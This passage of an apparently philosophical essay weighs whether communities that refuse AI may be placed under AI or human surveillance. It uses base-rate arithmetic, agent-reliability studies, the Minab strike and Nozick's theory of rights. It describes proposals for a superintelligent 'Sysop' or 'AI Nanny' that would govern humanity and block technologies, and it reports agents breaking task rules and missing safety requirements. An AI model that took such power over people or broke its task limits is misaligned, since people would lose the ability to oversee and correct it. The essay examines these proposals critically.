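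In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggested that someone who hated interference might notice nothing until they tried to aim a laser at somebody's house and their equipment reported an "illegal operation". He admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy. An Amish farmer who never used AI could be governed by one all his life without encountering it. The AI might also decide the rules, because Yudkowsky wanted it, rather than its programmers, to work out whether there should be a Sysop at all.

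The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a less ambitious system, an "AI Nanny", in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large number of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of humanity would oppose, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that human authorities will not keep up. He disliked the idea, but compared the Nanny to government, which he also considered offensive but necessary.

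These limits would do little for people who have refused AI. A majority can easily outvote 400,000 Amish, who are about 0.005% of humanity. Two hundred years is about seven generations, so nobody alive at the start would live to see the end. The Nanny would also have a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which is much more than enforcing a few prohibitions. Goertzel did hope that people could remain "legacy humans" if they wanted to. His journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that holds back greater machine intelligence forever.

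According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. If they are right, the Nanny is not a shortcut. Goertzel had already answered a similar complaint by saying that an AI's goals are much easier to keep stable if the AI does not radically rewrite itself. But he conceded that nobody could specify the goals precisely and that the AI might misinterpret them.

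The institute that published Yudkowsky's scenario later renamed itself MIRI and now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence instead. Any AI enforcement in the near future would have to use systems much like today's, which make mistakes that the Sysop was supposed to avoid.

### What machines could do better

Machines can watch far more people than human officers can, and they can respond faster. If one officer could follow ten camera feeds at once, watching 400,000 Amish around the clock, with one feed per person, would require 40,000 officers on duty at all times. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the regime would need some 168,000 staff, or about two for every five Amish.

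AI enforcers might also be fairer. They have no personal feuds like the police chief's at Pawapuri, though they can still treat some groups worse than others if their makers trained them on unrepresentative data.

Some families would also rather have a program look around their kitchen than a constable, because a program can examine a video and delete it without any person seeing it, while a constable might gossip with the neighbours. This benefits people who object to snooping, but it doesn't address an objection to AI. Someone with that objection might prefer the constable because he can sit down and listen to an explanation.

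### The false-alarm problem

People plotting to destroy civilisation are so rare that even an excellent test for them would mostly flag innocent people. If one person in a million is a plotter, as in the earlier example, a community of 400,000 would contain 0.4 plotters on average. Suppose a test catches every plotter and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, which would be superb accuracy for predicting human behaviour. It would flag about 400 innocent people, usually no plotters, and only rarely more than one.

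Let π be the share of people who are plotters, s the share of plotters whom the test catches, and f the share of innocent people whom it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person really is a plotter is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

With π at one in a million, s at 1 and f at one in a thousand, this comes to about 0.1%.

Bostrom thinks that if attacks destroyed a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions locking up anyone who seems more than 1% likely to attempt such an attack. This test fails even those harsh standards because it flags a thousand innocent people for every plotter. To meet the 1% threshold, it could wrongly flag only about one person in 10,000.

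Repeated screening makes the problem worse. If the regime ran the test daily and the errors were independent, it would produce 146,000 false alarms a year. An innocent person would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵) and a 97% chance within ten years.

Real mistakes would probably not be independent. If the software mistakes sheep dip for something dangerous, it may do so every time the farmer dips his sheep. Fewer people would then come under suspicion, but the same people would be suspected repeatedly. They would tend to be people whose ordinary work differs from the footage the model was trained on, and Amish farmers could easily be among them.

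Further evidence helps a great deal if its errors have different causes. Each positive test multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by s/f, which is 1,000 here. The odds start at one to a million, rise to one to a thousand after the first test, and are about even after a second, independent one. On average, 0.4 innocent people would then remain under suspicion. But a second model examining the same video would repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If it repeated half of them, 200 innocent people would remain. A supplier's delivery records or a conversation at the farm would be a better second test.

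Requiring two alarms also lets more plotters escape. If each alarm independently detects 90% of plotters, both will detect only 81%, far below the reliability Bostrom asks for.

Testing could also be limited to fewer people. The last two rows of the table illustrate this with invented numbers. In one, only 400 residents can reach laboratory equipment, and a plotter would have to be among them. In the other, the 80 attackers who relocated in the earlier example arrive among 8,000 visitors.

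| Who undergoes the test | Innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 residents, once | 400 | 0.4 |
| 400,000 residents, daily for a year, independent mistakes | About 122,000 | 0.4 |
| 400,000 residents, two independent tests | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 400,000 residents, second test repeats half the mistakes | 200 | 0.4 |
| 400 residents with access to equipment, once | 0.4 | 0.4 |
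| 8,000 visitors, 80 of them attackers, once | 8 | 80 |

The test that is nearly useless on residents would be right roughly ten times out of eleven on those visitors. It would be right less often if attackers were rarer among them, but any place that attracts attackers has more reason to screen arrivals than to screen residents.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. Polite visits to 400 households would be an annoyance that a regime could apologise for, but if drones detained 400 people, somebody would probably get hurt. Officers who learn that 999 alarms in a thousand are false may also stop taking them seriously, and could then miss a real plotter.

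### How reliable the machines are

Nobody can directly measure how well an AI system recognises people who plan to destroy civilisation, because there are too few of them to test it on. The nearest evidence comes from military targeting and from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 by giving them the same tasks five times. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Models that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and some did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The paper scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the model completes it. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores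 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64.

This weakens the claim that machines would treat everyone alike. Two neighbours with the same equipment in their barns might get different verdicts, and the same neighbour might get different verdicts on different days.

The newest models broke the rules of their tasks much less often, and their stated confidence matched their performance better. But on one of the two benchmarks they were not noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which an enforcement system would need to do to decide when to call a person.

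Newer models are still inconsistent. ShellBench, a test from November 2026, uses everyday tasks that involve emails, calendars and receipts, some of them out of date. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that 15.7% of all attempts missed at least one safety requirement. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

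Neither test involved surveillance, and a narrow program that only recognises laboratory equipment may be much more dependable than a general agent. But Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks on the models, and a plotter would try to fool the system.

They recommend holding an agent to a higher standard the more it does without a human. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant, but they would not let it act alone if it fails unpredictably the rest of the time. By that reasoning, a drone should have to be more reliable than software that searches satellite pictures. They note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Watching 400,000 people day and night adds up to 3.5 billion hours a year, so enforcement machines that met the aviation standard for every hour of watching could still make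 three or four catastrophic mistakes a year in that one community.

### What happened at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they killed 123 children; other counts of the dead, including adults, are higher. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon was using Maven, a system that combines satellite pictures with other intelligence, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Humans made the final decisions, so in the terms used here, AI was helping to choose whom people would act against.

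The mistake began in the main American database, which still listed the school's land, once part of a military compound, as a military site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

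Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also holds people responsible, though it warns that automation could in the worst case make deadly errors at scale. Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school by itself. But software prepared the decision and a person approved it, which is what people who propose human oversight of AI enforcement usually have in mind, and this arrangement did not catch a mistake that was visible in satellite pictures.

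The Minab school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). An Amish schoolhouse would have no website or social media accounts. Official records about people who live offline are probably more likely to be out of date, and a distant official has fewer ways to discover the errors. Peacetime police work is at least slower than the opening of a war, and an officer who has to walk up to a building can see signs that it is a school, such as a playground.

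### No one to answer to

A person can approve a decision without really considering it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes automation bias, the human tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had labelled the plane a fighter and the crew fired although other data contradicted the label.

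The people and organisations involved can also shift responsibility to one another. An officer can say that the system flagged the house, his agency can say that the officer decided, and the manufacturer can say that the data were wrong. Crootof points out that under the law of war, if nobody acted wilfully, nobody is criminally liable and nothing guarantees compensation for the victims. More than 120 days after the Minab strike, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, according to Associated Press (2026).

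Ordinary courts offer more than this when police make a mistake in peacetime. A regime could improve on them by naming one official who answers for every intervention, and by compensating people without making them prove fault. Crootof has long argued for compensating civilians this way when armies harm them by accident.

Under any such rule, people who had organised their lives around not needing AI would still need it to stay out of trouble with the law. A family that wanted to contest a model's score would need an AI expert, and perhaps another model, to find out what had gone wrong. The company that ran the system could change how the police treated the community by updating the software.

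### Human inspectors and self-policing

The regime could keep AI outside the community and send only people in. Officials would use any software they liked to analyze satellite images, customs records and suppliers' orders. Inspectors would check cargo and newcomers at the boundary, where the screening figures suggest checks are most effective. If something inside needed a closer look, inspectors would go in person, with evidence they could explain to the residents.

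Among the options that still involve regular outside checks, this one respects the most kinds of refusal. Nobody in the community has to use or house AI, and a human decides what happens to its members. It suits an island or a small state better than an Amish district, which has no boundary except where goods are bought or delivered. It is also slow, and if an attacker could finish before an inspector arrived, the authorities would be tempted to let machines intervene.

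A community could also police itself, with outside auditors to check that it does. Amish neighbours already know what happens on each other's farms. Without any machine, they could agree to report certain equipment and strangers who want to rent a barn.

Auditors would have trouble proving that this worked. They could send people with suspicious requests and check whether the community reported them. A community that missed a tenth of such cases would have only a 4% chance of reporting 30 in a row (0.9³⁰), so 30 successes are fairly good evidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 tests, and the community would realize it was being tested long before they were finished.

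Self-policing is weakest against a trusted member. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to be a key part of verifying AI treaties, but in a small church a person who reports his cousin to outsiders may lose his family and livelihood. The regime would have to offer him somewhere to go, and even then many people would stay silent.

### Releasing only the answer

An inspector checking a barn for a DNA synthesiser doesn't need to read the household's letters. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce agreed limits on who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

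"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" divides the problem into five parts. For a sealed camera in a family's barn, input privacy means that inspectors never see the video. Output privacy means that they cannot work backwards from the result of the check to learn more about the family. Input verification shows that the video came from this barn, and output verification shows that the agreed check ran on it. Flow governance means that nobody can change the check without the consent of everyone entitled to a say.

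Weapons inspectors have managed something similar without AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the closed canister. The SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's single one, so nobody had to open it. The paper adds that trained experts can independently check such physical measurements, and that no comparable method exists yet for AI systems. An abstaining community could not easily repeat an AI system's classification of a farmer as suspicious, although it could hire a chemist to retest a sample from a barn.

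Inspectors can answer only simple questions with dogs and neutron counters. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes using a capable AI model as a trusted third party. The model would process private information, release only a limited answer and keep no memory of the rest. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models inside secure hardware, so that several parties can verify what the model computed. Such a system might determine whether a notebook contains weapon plans without showing anyone the notebook.

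Protecting a family's privacy conflicts here with respecting its refusal of AI, because the model would keep the family's secrets from other people by reading all of them itself. Someone who feared gossip or blackmail might welcome that, but an elder who had kept AI out of the house on principle would probably consider it the worst option available.

A sealed system would still make mistakes. If it were wrong about one innocent person in a thousand, it would answer "yes" about 400 innocent people, and a bare "yes" gives the accused no evidence to dispute. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some privacy tools could reduce accountability, and they ask for whom the resulting flow of information is "ideal". The system also could not report on places it does not cover. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges this limit for data centres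 that lack its special hardware, and the same limit would apply to a shed without a sensor.

Flow governance offers a partial remedy for the bare "yes". Trask and colleagues compare it to a safe-deposit box with several keys. The regime could seal the evidence so that opening it required two keys, one held by the authorities and one by someone the community had chosen. After a false alarm, the family could ask both keyholders to open the record and clear its name. If the alarm was real, the community's keyholder might refuse to open it, so the regime would need a judge who could overrule that refusal, and the community would need some reason to trust the judge.

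## Justifying coercion by the risk an unmonitored territory poses

The most direct justification for monitoring people who have said no is the danger to everybody else. The argument is that people may stop others from imposing grave risks on them, and an unmonitored territory imposes such a risk, so outsiders may monitor it even if every resident objects. Sealed cameras and shared keys might make monitoring easier to live with, but they don't explain why outsiders may impose it.

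Almost everyone accepts that people may act against grave risks. Police arrest drunk drivers who have not yet hit anybody, for example. It is harder to say how large a risk must be to justify this. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights, Robert Nozick considered setting a limit on expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity). He found no principled place to set it, because people who believe that stealing a penny violates a right cannot easily say that harms below a certain size don't count.

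The claim that an unmonitored territory imposes a risk is more doubtful. A drunk driver creates the danger himself, whereas an Amish family that keeps cameras out of its barn endangers others only if someone builds a weapon there, and that person would most likely be a stranger to the family.

### Who would be doing the harm?

Nozick distinguishes an aggressor, who chooses to attack, from an "innocent threat", such as a man thrown down a well who will crush you when he lands. You could save yourself by vaporising him with a ray gun, but he did not choose to threaten you. An "innocent shield" threatens nobody, but stopping the attack will hurt him, as when an aggressor straps prisoners to the front of a tank. Nozick thought that innocent threats needed principles of their own and admitted that he was avoiding the problem. Philosophers still disagree about whether you may kill the falling man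 to save your life. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may, and Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that you may not, just as you may not kill a bystander to save yourself.

A regime would also deal with people whose property someone else misuses and a great many bystanders. The limits in the table are judgements, but under most moral views the burdens would rank in roughly this order.

| Position | Example | What others may make the person bear |
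|---|---|---|
| Aggressor | A resident growing a pathogen to release it | Whatever force it takes to stop him |
| Innocent threat | A farmer who has caught the virus without knowing it | Isolation, with food and care, until he can no longer infect anyone |
| Innocent shield | A family living above a hidden laboratory | Evacuation, and some danger if there is no safer way to stop the attack |
| Owner of a misused place | A farmer who rented his barn to the attacker | A search of the barn and questions about the tenant |
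| Bystander | A neighbour who has never met the tenant | Small burdens that everyone shares, such as a delay at a checkpoint |

Nearly everyone in an abstaining community is a bystander. A few might one day own a place that someone else misuses, and even an innocent owner has to allow a justified search. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper that was not suspected of any crime, because a judge had found good reason to think that photographs of an assault on officers were there. But the police needed a reason to search that particular office. Permanent cameras in every barn would treat every farmer as if there were already reason to think that someone was misusing his barn.

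A farmer who refuses monitoring has an ordinary barn, which would become unusually attractive to attackers only because the rest of the world had begun monitoring its own barns. Someone might compare him to a man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground, but that man has created an unusual hazard himself.

If the farmer knows that attackers are looking for places like his and still takes cash from a stranger without asking questions, he shares some responsibility for what follows. That would justify requiring him to ask questions and report what he sees, which is much less than constant surveillance.

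### Nozick's independents

Nozick imagines a world without a state in which people pay private agencies to protect their rights, and one agency comes to dominate each area. A few "independents" refuse to join. He suggests that this might have happened in America if settlers had not driven Native Americans off their land and if some of those Native Americans had refused to join the settlers' society. He also cites John Locke's view that nobody may force a person into civil society.

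The independents punish anyone they believe has wronged them, and the agency's clients worry that they will punish the wrong person. Compensation is little use to a client who has been killed. Nozick therefore lets the agency forbid independents to use methods against its clients that it considers unreliable. But an independent might never have made a mistake, and the ban leaves him unable to defend himself. Under Nozick's "principle of compensation", people who gain security by forbidding an act that only might have caused harm must make up for the disadvantage they impose.

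Robert Nozick uses the example of a person with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. He might have driven all his life without an accident, and the ban is a serious disadvantage in a society built around cars. Nozick argues that the people it makes safer must therefore help pay for his taxis, but only for the part of the fares that exceeds what a car would have cost him. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them. For independents, who enforce their own rights instead of joining the dominant protection agency, the cheapest compensation is free or subsidised protection against the agency's clients.

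The philosopher Eric Mack, in an essay marking the book's fiftieth anniversary, sorts these cases by degree of risk. People have to tolerate small risks, may suppress large ones without paying, and may intervene against those in between if they pay. Suppose a neighbour's huge dead tree has a 10% chance of falling on your house in a storm. Mack thinks you can require him to have it taken down, but you might have to pay the tree surgeon.

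An unmonitored barn is more like the dead tree than like the independents, who do the dangerous thing themselves. The comparison with the tree is still poor, because a tree can fall in a storm without anyone's decision, while a barn harms nobody until someone chooses to misuse it.

Mack also finds in Nozick a right to inspect. The agency may demand evidence that an independent's methods are sound, even if they are no riskier than its own, as long as it compensates him. This comes closest to a right to monitor people who have done nothing wrong. But the independents have the same right to inspect the agency, and Nozick accepts that the agency's monopoly rests on its strength rather than on any special entitlement. By this reasoning, an Amish church could demand to inspect the AI companies, but it could not force them to let it in.

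### Restraining people before they act

Nozick was much more doubtful about restraining people for what they might decide to do later. Suppose one country spins a roulette wheel that has a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of a war on its neighbour. He thought the neighbour would be justified in striking in self-defence, but not if the country were only building up its army, with the same 2.5% chance that it would attack some day. The probability and the harm are the same in both cases, but in the second the harm depends on a wrong decision that nobody has made yet.

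He suggests the principle that others may not forbid an act that is harmless in itself merely because it makes a later wrong decision more likely. The simplest form of this principle would even protect someone who publishes the plans of a bank's alarm system, since a robber would still have to decide to use them. The farmer who keeps cameras out of his barn has done less to help a criminal than the publisher has.

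Nozick uses "preventive restraint" to cover both locking people up and ordering them to report to an official every week. He argues that if the authorities may do this, they must compensate the people they restrain. He imagines a detention centre with resort hotels, pleasant enough that people try to get themselves sent there. He concludes that there is "little, if any, scope for legitimate preventive restraint".

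Nozick left the matter open. He conceded that every legal system that bans private revenge does so partly as a precaution, and did not know whether justice allows that ban to be treated differently from other precautions. He also accepted that a country that waits for its neighbour's decision may be in a weaker position when the attack comes. If the attack is a virus that kills more than a billion people, the country could lose any chance to respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that he left room for rights to give way to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror".

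### Is payment enough?

The most common objection to the principle of compensation is a dilemma that Nozick himself raised. If the agency has a right to stop the independents, it owes them nothing, and if it has no such right, it should leave them alone. He answered that a right to forbid an action may be conditional on compensating the people forbidden. Varden (2009) argues in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* that compensation is either superfluous, given what Nozick says about people's rights to fair procedures, or at odds with his commitment to consent.

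Lawyers would describe the conflict with consent as one between two ways of protecting a right. A property rule requires others to get your permission, while a liability rule lets them go ahead without it if they pay for the damage. A family protected by a property rule could refuse a camera at any price, but a liability rule would let officials install it and compensate the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick uses liability rules to justify the agency's power but returns to property rules when he discusses people's labour and possessions. He also wrote that letting people cross others' boundaries for a payment uses those others as means.

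Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, points to independents who refuse the payment. Nozick seems to think that offering it prevents a rights violation even if they refuse. On this view, a regime could avoid violating an Amish elder's rights by offering him money it knew he would never accept.

In one real case, an offer of compensation has not ended a dispute over taken land. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to Sioux tribes for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The tribes want the land back and have refused the money, which has since grown to more than $1 billion.

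### What could a regime offer people who do not want AI?

A community that wants nothing from AI may still need money. Amish families, for example, buy farmland and often pay hospital bills from church funds instead of insurance. A regime could contribute to those funds to compensate farmers for days lost to inspections. But no payment could make up for a camera in the room where a family worships.

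Under Nozick's own measure, communities that refuse AI might be owed nothing. He requires payment for disadvantages compared with the normal situation, and if everybody on Earth wore one of Bostrom's freedom tags, wearing one would be normal. An Amish farmer could rightly reply that the tag takes far more from him than from a neighbour who already carries a phone, but this measures the loss by his own values. If he sincerely says that no payment would make up for it, the authorities can never pay enough.

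Payment in kind is more promising. Nozick allows those who impose a restriction to reduce the disadvantage it causes and compensate only for what remains. For a community that has refused AI, this would mean covering the extra cost of a regime that keeps AI out. At Bostrom's hypothetical price, tags for the Amish would cost $56 million. The same money would pay for 560 human inspectors at an assumed $100,000 a year each, or one for about every 700 people. The inspectors could not watch everyone, but they could visit farms and talk to landlords.

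The Sentinelese seem to want only for outsiders to stay away. Better patrols around their island would help with that and would also keep attackers away. But India already owes them protection from poachers, so it could not count that protection as compensation for a new intrusion.

Nozick thought that having to pay compensation would discourage the public from imposing restraints it did not need. People who want surveillance would at least have to decide whether it was worth more to them than the cost of a gentler alternative.

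### When a state cannot or will not stop an attacker

International lawyers have argued for decades about a similar problem, in which an armed group attacks one country from the territory of another whose government neither sent nor controls the group. According to *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012), the victim may use force there without the host's consent only if the host is unwilling or unable to suppress the threat. If Hezbollah attacked Israel from Turkey, for example, Deeks (2013) would let Israel act against the group there only with Turkey's consent or after determining that Turkey would not or could not deal with it.

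Lawyers dispute whether the "unable or unwilling" doctrine is law. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, count at least ten countries that openly endorse it, including the United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey. Critics call it the self-serving invention of a few powerful states. In *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (Opinio Juris, 2011), Kevin Jon Heller criticised Deeks for not engaging with rulings of the International Court of Justice, including one from 2004 that described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by another state.

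Even the doctrine's defenders find it vague. *Unwilling or Unable* warns that states and scholars have hardly discussed what the test requires, which undermines its legitimacy. An article in Just Security objects that the doctrine does not explain what happens to the host state's right not to have force used on its territory. Ahmed (2013), in *Defending weak states against the "unwilling or unable" doctrine of self-defense*, adds that weak states suffer from inequalities of power and information, and proposes that the Security Council help establish the facts.

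Blum and Goldberg change the doctrine's basis, justifying entry into the territory by necessity rather than self-defence. They borrow from private law, where a person in an emergency may use someone else's property but has to pay for the damage. In a well-known Minnesota case from 1910, a shipowner who kept his steamer tied to a dock during a storm had to compensate the dock's owner, although staying there had been the right decision. Blum and Goldberg conclude that a country owes compensation for the damage it causes when it enters a state that is merely unable to stop an attacker. They think fairness may also require payment for violating the state's sovereignty.

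Their reasoning is a good guide to what should happen if attackers actually set up a laboratory in an abstaining community. Outsiders would be allowed to go in and stop them if nobody there could do so in time, but would then have to repair any damage they caused. An isolated people would clearly count as unable to stop the attackers. A state that had refused surveillance on principle is harder to classify, since it might be eager to arrest the attackers but unable to find them without the surveillance it refused.

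None of this justifies monitoring in advance. The doctrine applies only when a group on a state's territory already poses an imminent danger, so a country that lacks surveillance but harbors no such group would not meet the test. Bostrom's comparison of a state that declines surveillance to a haven for pirates omits this difference, since a pirate haven already shelters people who pose a danger.

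### Five million expected lives

The numbers may seem to make all these distinctions irrelevant. In the earlier model, exempting 400,000 people adds a 0.4% chance each year that someone succeeds in a catastrophic attack. If a success kills 1.2 billion people, monitoring the territory saves

0.004 × 1.2 billion = 4.8 million

expected lives a year, or twelve for every resident. This is an average over many possible years, and in almost all of them nobody would die.

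It is hard to think of any form of surveillance that would harm 400,000 people as much as that. If constant monitoring made every year of their lives 10% worse, together they would lose the equivalent of 40,000 years of life annually. If each victim of the catastrophe would otherwise have lived for another 40 years, this loss is as bad as 1,000 deaths. Monitoring would then be worthwhile if it removed an annual risk of one in 1.2 million. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate of 0.4% were almost 5,000 times too high.

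People who accept this conclusion reason much as safety regulators do when they routinely spend money and restrict freedom to prevent unlikely disasters. They would add that ignoring a danger because it is improbable leads to more deaths on average, and that nobody needs an exact probability when the margin is so large.

Others think the argument justifies too much. The same arithmetic would favour killing all 400,000 residents, since within a month that would save as many lives in expectation as it took. Supporters of monitoring can reply that killing is unnecessary because cameras would be enough, but that protects the residents' lives only as long as a less harmful method works.

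The model also makes every unmonitored person look implausibly dangerous, which is more a reason to doubt the model than to fear those people. The United States has around 40,000 road deaths a year and some 240 million licensed drivers, or one death a year for every 6,000 drivers. At the model's twelve expected deaths a year, an Amish farmer without a camera would be about 70,000 times as dangerous as the average motorist.

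The result is precise but only as reliable as the four guesses multiplied to get it: how many people want to destroy civilisation, how often they succeed, how many people a success kills and how many attempts monitoring stops. If each true figure were ten times lower, monitoring would save 480 expected lives a year, and by the same arithmetic the surveillance would do more harm than good. The guesses could also be too low.

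The 0.4% comes from the version of the model in which no attacker moves to the territory, so all of the danger comes from the residents. Using it against a peaceful community like the Amish therefore means arguing that the Amish themselves might be aggressors, not that outsiders might misuse their land. The much higher risks in the model came from newcomers, whom the authorities could monitor instead.

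Nozick would refuse to add up the lives, because he held that there is "no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". Many philosophers take the less absolute view that rights can be overridden when the consequences of respecting them are bad enough. A certain loss of 1.2 billion lives would surely be bad enough. But if a small and unmeasured chance of such a loss also counts, any right can be overridden, because anyone who wants to override it can describe a catastrophe that might follow from respecting it.

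The evidence required could instead depend on how much a measure burdens people. A rough guess may be enough to justify asking landlords to record who rents their barns. A camera in a family's home should require specific evidence about that family or that building. Under this standard, some attackers whom constant surveillance would have caught might go undetected, and its supporters have to accept that one of them could kill a billion people.

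## Justifying the regime by benefit, fairness and reasonable agreement

Arguments from risk concern the danger that people who refused AI might pose to everyone else. But a regime would also protect those people, since an engineered virus would be as deadly to an Amish farmer as to a programmer. Its defenders can therefore argue that people who benefit from the regime owe something in return, that they would agree to it if they understood the danger, or that nobody could reasonably object to it.

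### Owing a share

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. If three neighbours dig a well and a fourth, who refused to help, takes water from it, most people would say he owes them some work.

The fourth neighbour could have left the well alone, but nobody can decline protection from a pandemic. Robert Nozick thought that people cannot simply hand out benefits and then demand something in return. He imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system and assigns each adult one day a year to run it. You have enjoyed the broadcasts, but you never agreed to take part. When your day comes, Nozick says, you don't have to run the system, even if your 364 neighbours all take their turns.

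The philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains that, in his view, people can accept a benefit they could not have avoided only if they know that a cooperative scheme provides it and think it worth the burdens. By this standard, few abstaining communities would owe a global regime anything. An elder who would rather face the danger than live with cameras has received protection without accepting it, and so would the Sentinelese, who would not know that the regime existed.

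The political theorist George Klosko (1987) replies in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* that Nozick chose a trivial benefit. Klosko imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, but one man would rather carry on as usual. Klosko has little doubt that the man must do his part, even though he never asked to be defended.

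In Klosko's view, a scheme can bind people who never agreed to it if it meets three conditions. The benefit must be worth the burden on the people who provide it, it must be something that everyone presumably needs for an acceptable life, and the scheme must distribute benefits and burdens fairly. The scheme's members, not the person who refuses, must show that it meets these conditions.

Everyone clearly needs protection from an attack that could kill more than a billion people, but a regime is worth its burdens only if it works. Klosko thinks that the defenders of the Alamo, surrounded by a much larger Mexican army, could not have obliged a dissenter to join them, because their resistance was almost certain to fail. Nor would anyone be obliged to accept a monitoring system that attackers could easily evade. Chip tracking burdens abstainers so little that even modest protection would justify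 it, but sensors in homes would have to provide a great deal of protection, and nobody has shown that they would.

Fair distribution is the hardest condition to meet. Klosko allows unequal burdens, since some soldiers die while others have pleasant duties, but he requires good grounds for the difference. In another of his examples, car exhaust is making people ill, so the inhabitants restrict driving and modify their cars. A man without a car would breathe the cleaner air and have nothing to modify, but it would be odd to call him a free rider. An Amish farmer is in much the same position when others restrict dangerous AI, because he already observes a stricter limit than theirs. He could be a free rider only on the monitoring, if others put up with it and he did not.

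### Can anyone free-ride on a regime that allows no exemptions?

Even that charge faces a difficulty. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) briefly imagines a country whose defence would fail if a single person did not contribute. He says fair play would not apply there, because nobody could enjoy the protection without contributing to it. He dismisses the case as fanciful, but people who say that no territory can be exempt from AI monitoring are describing exactly this kind of regime.

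Fair play is a weak argument for universal monitoring in the case where such monitoring is supposed to be necessary. If one exempt district undoes everyone's protection, its residents gain nothing from the monitoring elsewhere, so they are not free-riding on it. They may be free riders if the protection survives without them, but then the protection doesn't require monitoring them.

The point is less clear when protection is only partial. In the earlier model, monitoring everywhere except one exempt territory cuts the expected number of successful attacks a hundredfold, from 80 a year to 0.8, even if 1% of attackers move there freely. But civilisation would still probably last less than a year, so the residents would have benefited very little.

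Klosko still thinks that everyone in the all-or-nothing country should follow its rules. But the reason would have to be that refusing harms others, which is the argument from risk again.

Where an exemption is safe, the people exempted might contribute in some other way. Klosko discusses Alicia, an 18-year-old who is called up for two years of military service but would rather make documentaries about the army. He would not let her choose, because people overrate their own contributions, and if everyone chose as she did there might be no army. These objections are much weaker when the rules specify the alternative. In the Second World War, for example, the United States let Amish conscripts do civilian work instead of fighting. A regime could ask Amish districts to report strangers who want to rent barns, and in return keep cameras out of their homes.

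Simmons objects more broadly that modern states are too large and impersonal to count as cooperative enterprises. A regime covering eight billion people would be even harder to count as one. He also suspects that Klosko's theory is really about a natural duty to help supply essential goods locally. Such a duty would not easily extend to stopping an attack that begins on another continent.

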